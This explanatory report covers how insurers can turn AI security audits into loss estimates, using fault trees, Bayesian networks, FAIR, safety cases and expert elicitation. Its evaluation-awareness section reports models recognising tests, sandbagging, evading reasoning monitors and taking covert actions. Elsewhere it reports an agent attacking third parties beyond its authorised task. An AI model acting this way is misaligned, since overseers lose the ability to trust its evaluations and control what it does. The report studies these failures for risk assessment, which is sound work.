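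### Errors that more tests do not remove

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble the attacks the model will face. If they don't, running more tests narrows the stated uncertainty but doesn't correct the error caused by the mismatch.

Language is one example. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the international evaluation network agree that safeguards may work differently in different languages. Suppose the auditor tests only in English, where the bypass rate is 1%, but a tenth of attackers write in languages where it is 20%. The overall rate is then 2.9%, and no number of extra English tests would reveal it.

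Small changes to the instructions can change the results just as much. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes a simulation in which the UK institute tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack third parties outside its authorised task. The model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. This rate fell substantially when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope. An insurer who saw only one of these rates could easily mistake it for a fixed property of the model.

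Requests from an attacker who adapts are not independent. Once a criminal finds a request that works, they can reuse it, so a bypass rate of 1% per request does not mean that 99% of future requests will fail. It is better to count a whole campaign, including rewording and new accounts, as one test. If 20 testers each run a campaign and none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate per campaign is 14%, even if they sent 10,000 requests between them. This is a better estimate of what a persistent criminal could do, but it does not cover attacks invented after the tests.

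Leaked test items lead the insurer to charge too much after a capability test and too little after a safeguard test. ISED advises evaluators to hold back a large share of their test items and compare the model's scores on public and private ones. Suppose the coding model exploits 60 of 100 public targets but 45 of 100 private ones of similar difficulty. The 15-point gap suggests a leak, but its 95% range runs from about 1 to 29 points, so this check also needs many items.

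NIST has started testing AI models on data that developers never see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme begins with models that process images as well as text, so it does not yet help an insurer worried about exploits.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real criminal, or it may hide a skill (sandbagging). It could also help more readily because it treats the request as a harmless exercise.

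The problem grew during 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested. The two models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. If GPT-6.2 Astra recognised more often that it was being tested, its scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour than GPT-6 Astra's.

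Evidence of deliberate underperformance is harder to interpret. Financial Express reports that OpenAI found examples of it when testing GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found mixed results. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model detected it was being evaluated and did worse as a result, but the evaluators used different tests, which could also explain the disagreement. Either way, an insurer with only one of these results would have been misled about how uncertain the model's abilities were.

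Auditors can check whether a model recognises a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but this check is becoming less useful as models get better at altering their reasoning on request. In OpenAI's tests of this ability, reported by Financial Express, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9% when the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring it. A count of remarks about being tested is therefore only a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test.

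The count is still useful. Suppose the coding model produces no bypass in 300 independent tests, but its output mentions being tested in 120 of them. A cautious auditor could discard those 120 and calculate the upper bound on the bypass rate from the other 180, which raises it from 1.0% to 1.7%. If the model also recognised the other 180 as tests without mentioning it, the results would support no bound on its behaviour in real use.

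An auditor with white-box access can try to suppress a model's recognition of tests and measure how its behavior changes, instead of only counting how often it mentions being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic did this in 2025. The model had called out its testers or refused to continue in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. Anthropic identified internal activity patterns connected with fake or suspicious content, suppressed them and ran the tests again. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its improvement. Suppressing activations can disturb a model in unrelated ways, so the auditor should also suppress some random patterns for comparison.

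The most promising check for hidden skills is the fine-tuning described earlier, in which training on a single correct answer restored abilities that models had been hiding. To make tests harder to recognise, the auditor can build them from real customer sessions, with permission, and send them from ordinary accounts. The company can also measure how often its monitors catch the same behaviour in real use. If that rate is much higher than in the tests, the tests are misleading.

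None of these checks is conclusive. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that special training had cut covert actions by its o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but warned that the model's better recognition of tests might confound the results. In September 2026, OpenAI added a statement to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The auditor should report the measured rate next to a second estimate that allows for test recognition, and explain the allowance. The allowance will involve guesswork, but omitting it amounts to assuming that recognition has no effect.

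### What the published guidance covers

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting every result with a range, running several trials per item, and checking AI judges against human decisions on a representative sample. It also warns that a provider may serve a compressed or badly configured version of a model, so evaluators should run a few items first and compare the scores with published ones.

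The guide suggests using two to five test items for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20 to 30% for the final score. If the insurer's auditor divided the 100 targets this way, only 20 to 30 would count toward the score. Even with no exploits, the upper bound would then be between 10% and 14%, far above the 5% limit. The guide presents the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that absolute numbers matter more. Since the auditor already has separate practice targets for tuning, it is better to keep all 100 targets for scoring.

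The guide also recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the model's work and the judge's decisions, along with the exact version of the test code, so that auditors can rescore an old audit if someone later finds a fault in the judge. It recommends preregistration too, which means settling the method and the draft form of the results before testing. An auditor who has preregistered can't quietly switch from the upper bound to the observed share after seeing the scores.

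The guide does not cover how to interpret results, but NIST has begun to. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft with a section on analysing and reporting results, and the report by Keller and colleagues followed in February. In August, NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessments.

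The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, the quantity that the insurer most needs. It appeared on 24 November and is open for comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies must now use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. NIST's guidance on evaluation is voluntary, so an insurer who wants an auditor to follow it has to put that in the contract.

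The network's members have not agreed on whether evaluations should use risk models. Some evaluators start from a theory of how what they measure could lead to harm, while others just want to know how well a model performs on a public benchmark. Both approaches are legitimate, but an insurer can't do much with a result unless someone has worked out which step of an attack it applies to.

### A reusable audit record

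An estimate is only useful to someone who knows what produced it. Researchers have proposed "audit cards", short standard forms that record the context of an evaluation as well as its result. ISED's minimum list has five items: the purpose of the measurement, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. A security audit also needs to record access, effort and expiry. For the coding model, with invented details, the record might look like this:

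| Field | What the auditor records | Entry for the coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Question and limit | The claim, and whether the limit applies to the observed share or the upper bound | Exploits for no more than 5% of targets, observed share |
| Model version | Version, file hashes, provider, filters and tools | 4.1, public API and coding agent, as sold on 1 December 2026 |
| Access | What the auditor could use, and what the company refused | Black-box access; request for activations refused |
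| Effort | Testers' skill, time, requests, accounts and token limits | Ordinary criminal skill, up to one day per target |
| Tests | Number, source, similarity to each other, and any leaks | 100 private targets, each in a different program |
| Judge | Scoring method, error rates and human checks | Exploits run against copies of the targets; no AI judge |
| Result | Raw counts, including runs that went wrong | 4 of 100; no runs excluded |
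| Uncertainty | Range, method and assumptions | Upper bound 8.9%, assuming independent targets |
| Test recognition | How often the model mentioned a test, and what the auditor did about it | Mentioned on 12 targets; no correction made |
| Interests | Who paid, and the auditor's other dealings with the company | Fixed fee from the insurer; no earlier work |
| Gaps | Threats and conditions not tested | Phishing, stolen weights, requests not in English |
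| Expiry | Date, and events that end the record's validity | Six months, or sooner after retraining, a changed filter, a new tool or a newly published attack that works |

The entry for test recognition should worry the insurer. If the auditor discarded those 12 targets and all four exploits came from the other 88, the upper bound would rise to about 10%. The insurer's analysts can't tell from the record whether that correction is right, but they have enough information to try it.

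The network's members did not agree on how flexible report templates should be, and ISED warns that rigid templates may encourage gaming. A sensible compromise is to fix the fields and let auditors write what they like in them, including "not tested" or "company refused". An auditor should never leave a field blank, because a reader can't tell whether a blank means there was nothing to report or nobody looked.

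ISED also distinguishes what evaluators can tell three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. The same record can serve all three if the auditor keeps the fields and counts the same and varies only the level of detail.

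## Choosing a risk-modelling framework

The insurer has an audit result of 4 exploits in 100 targets, with a range around that figure. To estimate losses, someone must also work out what else has to go wrong before a policyholder loses money, and how those events depend on each other. Engineers and security analysts have several frameworks for this, and researchers have adapted some for AI and added others. The frameworks need different evidence and produce different kinds of answer, from a probability to a written argument. The figures in the examples below are invented.

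### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the harm and works back to its causes. The analyst joins the causes with an AND gate if all of them must happen, or an OR gate if any one is enough.

For the coding model, the harm might be that a criminal breaks into a policyholder's network with an exploit from the model. Three things must happen: the criminal gets the exploit, the network still has the flaw, and the defenders fail to stop the intrusion in time. The criminal can get the exploit from the public product or from a business partner's preview version with looser filters. Suppose the public product yields an exploit in 5% of attempts (about the average that the audit supports) and the preview version in 2%. The flaw is open in 30% of networks, and defenders are too slow 20% of the time. If these events are independent:

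**criminal gets an exploit (OR) = 1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.02) = 6.9%**

**criminal breaks in (AND) = 0.069 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.41%**

That is about four break-ins in every 1,000 attempts. The tree also has two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the harm. There is one for each source of the exploit, and both include the open flaw and the slow defenders. Withdrawing the preview version would prevent just over a quarter of these break-ins, but halving the share of networks with the flaw would prevent half. The insurer might therefore gain more by making its policyholders install updates than by pressing the AI company.

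Drawing the gates also exposes vague thinking. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, and link its four causes in a sentence with one "and" and two "or"s. Taken literally, the sentence means that a platform's algorithms could destabilise the election just by amplifying the content, even if human overseers caught every fake. They presumably didn't mean this, and an analyst who had to draw the gates would notice the problem.

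A fault tree can include bypass rates and an inventory of the versions in use, but it covers only the failures that the analyst thought of. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that AI systems can create new routes to failure, and that analysts cannot easily break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid. In practice, the whole model has to be one box in the tree, with a measured failure rate.

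### Event trees

An event tree starts from an initial event and branches at each point where something could stop or limit the harm. If a criminal already has a working exploit from the coding model, the branches are whether the flaw is still unpatched, whether the defenders react in time and whether the victim's backups work, which they do 60% of the time.

| What happens | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
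|---|---|---|---|
| The victim has already fixed the flaw | 70% | $0 | $0 |
| The criminal gets in, but defenders react in time | 30% × 80% = 24% | $20,000 | $4,800 |
| Defenders are too slow, but the backups work | 30% × 20% × 60% = 3.6% | $200,000 | $7,200 |
| Defenders are too slow and the backups fail | 30% × 20% × 40% = 2.4% | $950,000 | $22,800 |

The expected loss is $34,800 for each exploit a criminal obtains. The insurer's earlier assumptions, a 6% success rate and $500,000 per success, give $30,000 because they leave out the cost of cleaning up after intrusions that defenders stop. Neither figure is the uplift, since some of these criminals would have got in without the model.

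The audit measures how often the first event happens, and perhaps how often the company's monitoring catches it. The other probabilities have to come from data about the victims, and an insurer may find many of them in its own claims files.

Analysts often use both kinds of tree. In a nuclear safety study, an event tree sets out the sequence of an accident, and analysts use a fault tree for each safety system to estimate how likely that system is to fail when the sequence reaches it. A "bow-tie" diagram joins the two around one critical event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right.

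Some accidents happen even though every part works as intended. For these, Touzet and colleagues suggest System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which models a system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. In one of their examples, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol while the human who could overrule it is delayed. The method finds dangerous interactions like this but does not estimate how often they occur.

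### Bayesian networks

Multiplying 30% by 20%, as in both trees, assumes that an open flaw and slow defenders are independent. They are probably correlated, because a business that neglects its updates may neglect its alarms too. Suppose one policyholder in five is neglectful, with the flaw open 70% of the time and slow defenders 50% of the time. For the rest, the figures are 20% and 12.5%. The averages are still 30% and 20%, but the chance of both together is now 9%, which is 1.5 times the 6% in the trees.

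A Bayesian network represents events or states, such as "this business is neglectful", as nodes, with arrows running from causes to effects. Each node has a table of conditional probabilities, which gives its probabilities for every combination of its causes' states. When analysts get evidence about one node, they recalculate the probabilities of the others.

This is useful for interpreting an audit of a model that may recognise tests. Suppose that before the audit the insurer thinks there is a 30% chance that the coding model's safeguards are weak, and a 20% chance that the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Strong safeguards pass the audit 95% of the time. Weak ones pass 10% of the time if the model doesn't recognise the test, and 90% of the time if it does, so their overall chance of passing is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. The model passes, and the insurer updates:

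**P(weak | pass) = (0.30 × 0.26) ÷ (0.30 × 0.26 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 10.5%**

Passing the safeguard test cuts the chance of weak safeguards from 30% to about 10%. If an auditor with white-box access then establishes that the model recognises the tests, the probability that a model with weak safeguards would pass rises from 0.26 to 0.90. The chance of weak safeguards goes back up to 29%, so the pass is almost no evidence that the safeguards are strong. If the auditor instead rules out recognition, the chance falls to 4%. Either finding changes how the test result should be interpreted, even though no one has rerun the test.

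A Bayesian network can combine audit results, incident reports and expert judgement. It makes every assumption visible, but it requires many of them. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 conditional probabilities unless the analyst simplifies it, and for AI most of them would be guesses. Touzet and colleagues warn that the arrows between nodes are also a strong assumption that can be hard to validate. When analysts know that two quantities move together but not why, they can use a copula, a function that describes the dependence without specifying its cause.

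### FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a leading method for expressing cyber risk in monetary terms. It splits risk into frequency and magnitude. Frequency depends on the number of attempts and their success rate, as in the simple formula for expected harm. Magnitude covers the victim's direct costs, such as repairs, and later costs, such as fines and lawsuits. The analyst gives each factor a range, and a Monte Carlo simulation draws values from these ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible annual losses.

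An audit of the coding model would help estimate the success rate, and possibly the number of attackers if the tests show how cheap an attack has become. The other estimates need data on crime and its costs.

The spread of losses can matter more than the average. Suppose there are 20 break-ins a year, costing $500,000 each on average and $10 million in total. If 98% of them cost about $204,000 and 2% cost $15 million, two years out of three have no large loss and total about $4 million. A year with one large loss totals about $19 million. No year totals $10 million, and an insurer that held only that much for claims would run out about one year in three.

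Touzet and colleagues criticise how analysts often apply FAIR. To keep the calculation manageable, analysts may assume that very large losses are rare or impossible and that the factors are independent, which can understate losses in the worst years. AI could make the assumption of independence especially dangerous. If someone publishes a request that reliably gets exploits from the coding model, hundreds of criminals may use it in the same week, and the insurer's policyholders will suffer losses at the same time. Researchers have proposed combining FAIR with Bayesian networks to account for such dependence.

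### Probability bands for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues, of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapted for AI the probabilistic risk assessment used in nuclear power and aerospace. Their method sacrifices precision for broader coverage. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" over an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the ways it can act on the world and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they build scenarios showing how it could lead to harm. They consider harm from both competence, such as a model that writes good exploits, and incompetence, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files. The insurer's scope statement covered only harm from competence, and this exercise could have caught the omission before testing began.

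The assessors then place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. Severity runs from "marginal but non-trivial" (at least one death or $10 million in damage) to "globally catastrophic" (at least 500 million deaths). Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten. To estimate likelihood, assessors can break a scenario into steps:

**P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)**

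Suppose the scenario is that criminals use the coding model this year in a wave of break-ins that costs at least $200 million, which is the second severity band. Multiplying probabilities of 80%, 5% and 10% gives 0.4%, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A lookup table then gives a risk level of 4 on a scale from 0 to 9.

The assessor uses audit results as evidence for particular steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a red team that got past a safety filter 30% of the time. The assessor considers how the test conditions compare with the scenario and records the figure as partial support for an estimate, rather than copying it directly into the formula. The output is a report card of risk levels, with a log of the reasoning behind them.

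The bands are too coarse for pricing. If better safeguards cut the chance of misuse from 5% to 1.5%, the harm becomes less than a third as likely, but the scenario stays at level 4. The method also leans towards caution. Assessors who still disagree after discussion keep the highest well-justified estimate, and the report card shows the worst scenario in each group instead of an average. A regulator looking for dangers may want that, but an insurer that priced policies this way would overcharge.

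The published tables also need care. The fourth severity band starts at 12 million people out of work for a year and the more severe fifth band at 15,000, which looks like a misprint. Odds of one in a billion fall into a gap between the two lowest likelihood bands. The spreadsheet that implements the method was still an alpha version in initial user testing when the paper appeared. Murray and colleagues describe its choice of scenarios as systematic but potentially overwhelming. The method is probably most useful for finding risks that a narrower model has left out.

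### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, and proposes safety cases as one way to do this.

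A safety case usually has a main claim, subclaims that together support it, and evidence for each subclaim. Its authors also list "defeaters", meaning conditions under which the argument would fail. For the coding model, the main claim might be that criminals will get exploits in no more than 5% of attempted break-ins. It could rest on five subclaims:

- The testers were at least as capable as ordinary criminals.
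- The test targets resemble the networks that criminals attack.
- The model behaves the same way outside tests.
- Customers get the version that the auditor tested.
- The company will find and block new bypasses quickly.

If each subclaim is 90% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To be 95% sure of all five, the company would need to be about 99% sure of each one. With twenty subclaims, it would need to be about 99.7% sure of each. If the subclaims aren't independent, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. A failed subclaim removes the stated reason for thinking the model safe, though it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

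Murray and colleagues concede that their own risk models partly share this problem. It is less serious for a risk model, because uncertain inputs widen the range of estimated losses but leave the result usable. An insurer can act on an estimate of "between $1 million and $8 million a year", but may not know what to do with an argument that is 59% likely to be sound.

The bigger difference is that someone writing a safety case looks for enough evidence to support a conclusion, whereas a risk modeller tries to map the ways harm could happen. Touzet and colleagues warn that a persuasive argument can hide failures nobody examined. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks safety cases encourage confirmation bias and would work better if their writers tried to show that the system is unsafe. Touzet and colleagues also criticise "substitution", in which a testable claim replaces an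 untestable one. The insurer's auditor did this by replacing "will not help attackers" with a limit on 100 test targets. That was reasonable, but someone has to justify drawing conclusions about the real world from those targets, and a safety case is a good place to do so.

A risk model and a safety case can therefore improve each other. The risk model can support or undermine the claim that the company has found and estimated the main hazards. For example, the fault tree above included a preview version with looser filters, which defeats the subclaim that all customers get the tested version. The safety case gives the modeller a list of controls and dependencies, and each defeater suggests a new branch for an event tree. Good evidence that the AI model lacks a necessary skill can justify a very low probability for every path that requires that skill.

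OpenAI adopted safety cases in the autumn of 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines did not cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* announced that the company had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review to move from research to use by staff and then to release.

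Outsiders will examine some of the underlying claims. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying that its four outside assessors complement its safety cases. Apollo Research will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends partly on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence if the reasoning is hard to detect.

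### Lessons from nuclear power and aviation

The nuclear industry was the first to model risk on a large scale. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 combined fault trees and event trees to estimate the likelihood and consequences of complex accidents. Four years later, a cascade of equipment failures and human errors led to the accident at Three Mile Island. Analysts had struggled to predict such cascades with the older methods but could represent them with the new ones. They now estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged, then how likely radioactive material is to escape, and then how much harm it would do to people and the environment.

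As well as using probabilities, nuclear regulators require plants to survive a fixed list of severe accidents under pessimistic assumptions. For example, the emergency cooling must protect the core after a major pipe break even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. The plant either passes or fails, however unlikely the accident is. Aviation also combines the two approaches. Since the 2000s, international rules have moved towards managing risks by likelihood and severity, but an airliner must still be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off.

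Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both kinds of analysis. The way engineers calculate very small probabilities weakens the case for copying them. Nobody could show by testing alone that a catastrophic failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours, since that would take about three billion hours without one. Engineers instead calculate the rate from failure records for the parts. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

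AI safeguards lack such records, and they may fail together. Suppose the coding model's refusals and its filter each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures were independent, one attack in 10,000 would beat both. If half of the attacks that beat the refusals also beat the filter, one in 200 would beat both. A model may also change every few weeks, whereas a pump of a given type behaves much the same next year. Attackers also look for the model's weaknesses, which has no equivalent in mechanical failures such as metal fatigue.

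The contrast can be overstated, because the analysts who modelled reactor risk in 1975 had few serious accidents to count and also relied on expert judgement. AI companies could improve later risk models by collecting failure records for filters, monitors and other controls. But these records would have to cover adaptive attacks, and they would go out of date faster than records for reactor pumps.

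Pass-or-fail tests are difficult to transfer to AI because, as Touzet and colleagues explain, nobody can list all the credible accidents for a general-purpose model, and models can find ways round safety rules. They want more research into AI whose safety developers can prove, and argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero. The industries they cite don't meet that standard. Aviation's limit is very small but above zero, and a reactor that can survive every listed accident may still have an unlisted one.

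Auditors can already do a modest version of this by sending forbidden commands directly to an agent's tools, as OWASP recommends. This test in effect assumes that the model obeys the attacker completely. Like the nuclear tests, it starts from the worst failure, so it doesn't require an estimate of how often the model fails.

### Matching the framework to the question

The insurer could probably build most of its risk model from an event tree and a FAIR-style simulation, adding a Bayesian network where two failures share a cause. SaferAI's six-step method similarly combines scenarios, expert estimates and simulation. The insurer should also ask to read the company's safety case, and treat each weak subclaim as a reason to widen an estimated range.

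| Audit question | Framework | What it gives | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which failures must combine for a criminal to succeed? | Fault tree | Probability of the harm, and the smallest combinations that cause it | Moderate: a rate for each cause, and evidence on whether the causes are independent |
| What happens after someone gets past the safeguards? | Event tree | Probability and loss for each outcome | Moderate: a rate for each branch, mostly from victims' records |
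| How far should a new finding change the conclusion? | Bayesian network | Updated probabilities for all linked events | High: a probability for every combination of causes, though experts can fill gaps |
| How much could policyholders lose in a year? | FAIR | A range of annual losses in money | High: attack frequency and loss sizes, including rare large losses |
| Which serious harms did the audit leave out? | Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | A risk level for each scenario, with reasons | Low for each scenario, but many hours of expert time |
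| Is there good enough reason to think this version is safe? | Safety case | An argument with its evidence and known weaknesses | Varies: strong evidence for every subclaim |
| Do the other controls hold if the model obeys an attacker? | Pass-or-fail test of a fixed list of failures | Pass or fail for each one | Low: a test of each control, and no failure rates |

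## Translating audit results into risk estimates

The insurer's risk model requires figures for attackers, attempts, successes and losses. The audit instead provides the coding model's results with its safeguards on, which were 4 exploits in 100 targets, and a count of the targets it can exploit with them off. Someone has to judge how much easier such a coding model would make a real break-in for a criminal.

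Murray and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, published a six-step method for this in December 2025. Their companion study of nine kinds of cyberattack is the most developed attempt so far to get from test scores to estimates of harm. The steps are:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into parameters that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline risk, without useful help from AI.
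4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI model that bear on the parameters.
5. Ask experts how each parameter changes as the indicators rise.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

### From a scenario to a baseline

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The method's example categories allow 560 combinations, so the researchers drop those that are unrealistic, rare, nearly identical to others or unlikely to change with AI. The nine that remained in the cyber study range from amateurs who alter invoices to a state that steals missile designs. Favouring attacks that have happened before makes the baseline easier to estimate, but it leaves out attacks that only AI would make possible.

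In one scenario close to the insurer's, a gang of about ten professionals with around $1 million in resources breaks into a small or mid-sized business through a flaw in a public-facing web application. The gang copies the victim's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. This gang is more skilled than the ordinary criminal in the insurer's scope statement, so the insurer could reuse the scenario's structure but not all of its numbers.

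The risk has the same four factors as before: attackers, attempts, success and harm. The researchers divide the probability of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, and keep only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack. These finer steps are easier to match with a particular test. But separate estimates for each listed route will miss unlisted routes, which an expert can allow for when estimating the overall chance that a gang gets in.

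For the baseline, Murray and colleagues relied on crime statistics, police reports and security firms' surveys. They started from about 700 "affiliates", groups that rent ransomware from a supplier. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size, that 80 of those attacked businesses of the right size, and that 32 of those both stole and encrypted data. About 10 of the 32 would get in by exploiting a flaw. An attack has nine steps that can fail, each with a success rate of between 50% and about 90%, which gives 6.4% for the whole chain. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery:

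**10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year**

Several of these inputs are weak. The researchers estimate the number of gangs at anywhere from 1 to 40, and attackers rarely publish their failures. As a check, the researchers calculated that each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year in ransoms before costs, which they found plausible.

They also tested one of the experts who reviewed the baselines. They sent him twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given, and he disputed all three. This is good evidence that he read the numbers critically, but they tested only one reviewer, and a plausible mistake may be harder to spot than a planted one.

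### The question for the experts

The next task is to connect the parameters to tests of AI models. Murray and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. They rejected most of the others because those used multiple-choice questions or an AI judge.

Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must get past some form of protection to find hidden text. The fastest human team's time on each puzzle indicates its difficulty. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had an AI model rank the tasks in four ways, merged the rankings and asked an expert to check a sample.

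Experts estimate how likely event Y would be for someone using a large language model (LLM) that "could perform all tasks up to task X". For example, if X is the hardest coding task a model can solve more than nine times in ten, how likely is a criminal group with full access to that model to succeed in writing a certain type of malware? Experts may also consider what else a model that good could probably do.

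The experts estimate the risk model's parameter for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and their estimates form a curve that relates benchmark score to parameter value. When a company releases a new model, anyone with its benchmark score can read the new value off the curve without consulting the experts again.

The experts follow the IDEA protocol, a structured procedure whose name stands for its four stages:

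1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence and answers alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between those limits.
2. **Discuss.** The experts compare answers and reasons with the help of a facilitator. They try to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, but they don't have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
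4. **Aggregate.** The researchers combine the second set mathematically.

Letting experts choose their own level of confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence, but the procedure is slow. The ransomware scenario has ten parameters to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to provide 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

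For the other eight scenarios, they used simulated experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five roles, such as malware engineer and threat analyst, and asked it for the same kinds of estimate. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The cyber study combines the experts' estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, the method of repeated random draws that FAIR also uses. Each round has three steps:

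1. The program picks one expert at random.
2. It draws a value for every parameter from the ranges that this expert gave.
3. It multiplies the values to get the annual harm.

The 100,000 rounds produce a distribution of results, from which the researchers can calculate an average and a range. Each round takes all its values from a single expert. An expert who expects AI to help with one step may expect it to help with the others too, and drawing each value from a different expert would hide that pattern.

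The simulation is necessary because multiplying best guesses gives the wrong average when the ranges are lopsided. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the study uses a PERT distribution, whose mean is:

**mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6**

The baseline ranges were 1 to 40 gangs, most likely 10, and 75 to 500 attempts per gang a year, most likely 200. The study treats the ends of these ranges as 5th and 95th percentiles. If they were absolute limits instead, the means would be 13.5 gangs and about 229 attempts per gang, or about 3,100 attempts a year in total, compared with 2,000 from the most likely values.

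The resulting range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average annual harm, not how much harm will vary from year to year, so the insurer can't use it to decide how much money to hold for a bad year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk where rare, enormous losses make up much of the total, and recommend modelling such losses separately.

### What the experts estimated

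SaferAI had tried a small version of the method earlier. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) reported a two-hour workshop about a single step, in which a criminal group creates malware to attack a large company. Without AI, the group had a 25% chance of success. The experts thought that the models of the time raised this to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

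Only seven experts finished, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question. The experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. For the second-hardest task, the final estimates were 55% to 60% in one group and 33% in the other. The first group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought the puzzles were too tidy to be good evidence about real malware work. Murray and colleagues recognise that more puzzles of the same kind would not settle this disagreement. Discussion within each group may also have made its members' answers more alike.

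The full cyber study gives estimates for every parameter. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' most likely values were:

| Parameter | Baseline | With AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Success at getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Success at running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
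| Success at gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Success at moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Success at locking the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $700,000 | $760,000 |

With the AI of late 2025, no parameter rises by more than about a fifth, but the increases multiply. If every most likely value were correct, together they would slightly more than double the harm.

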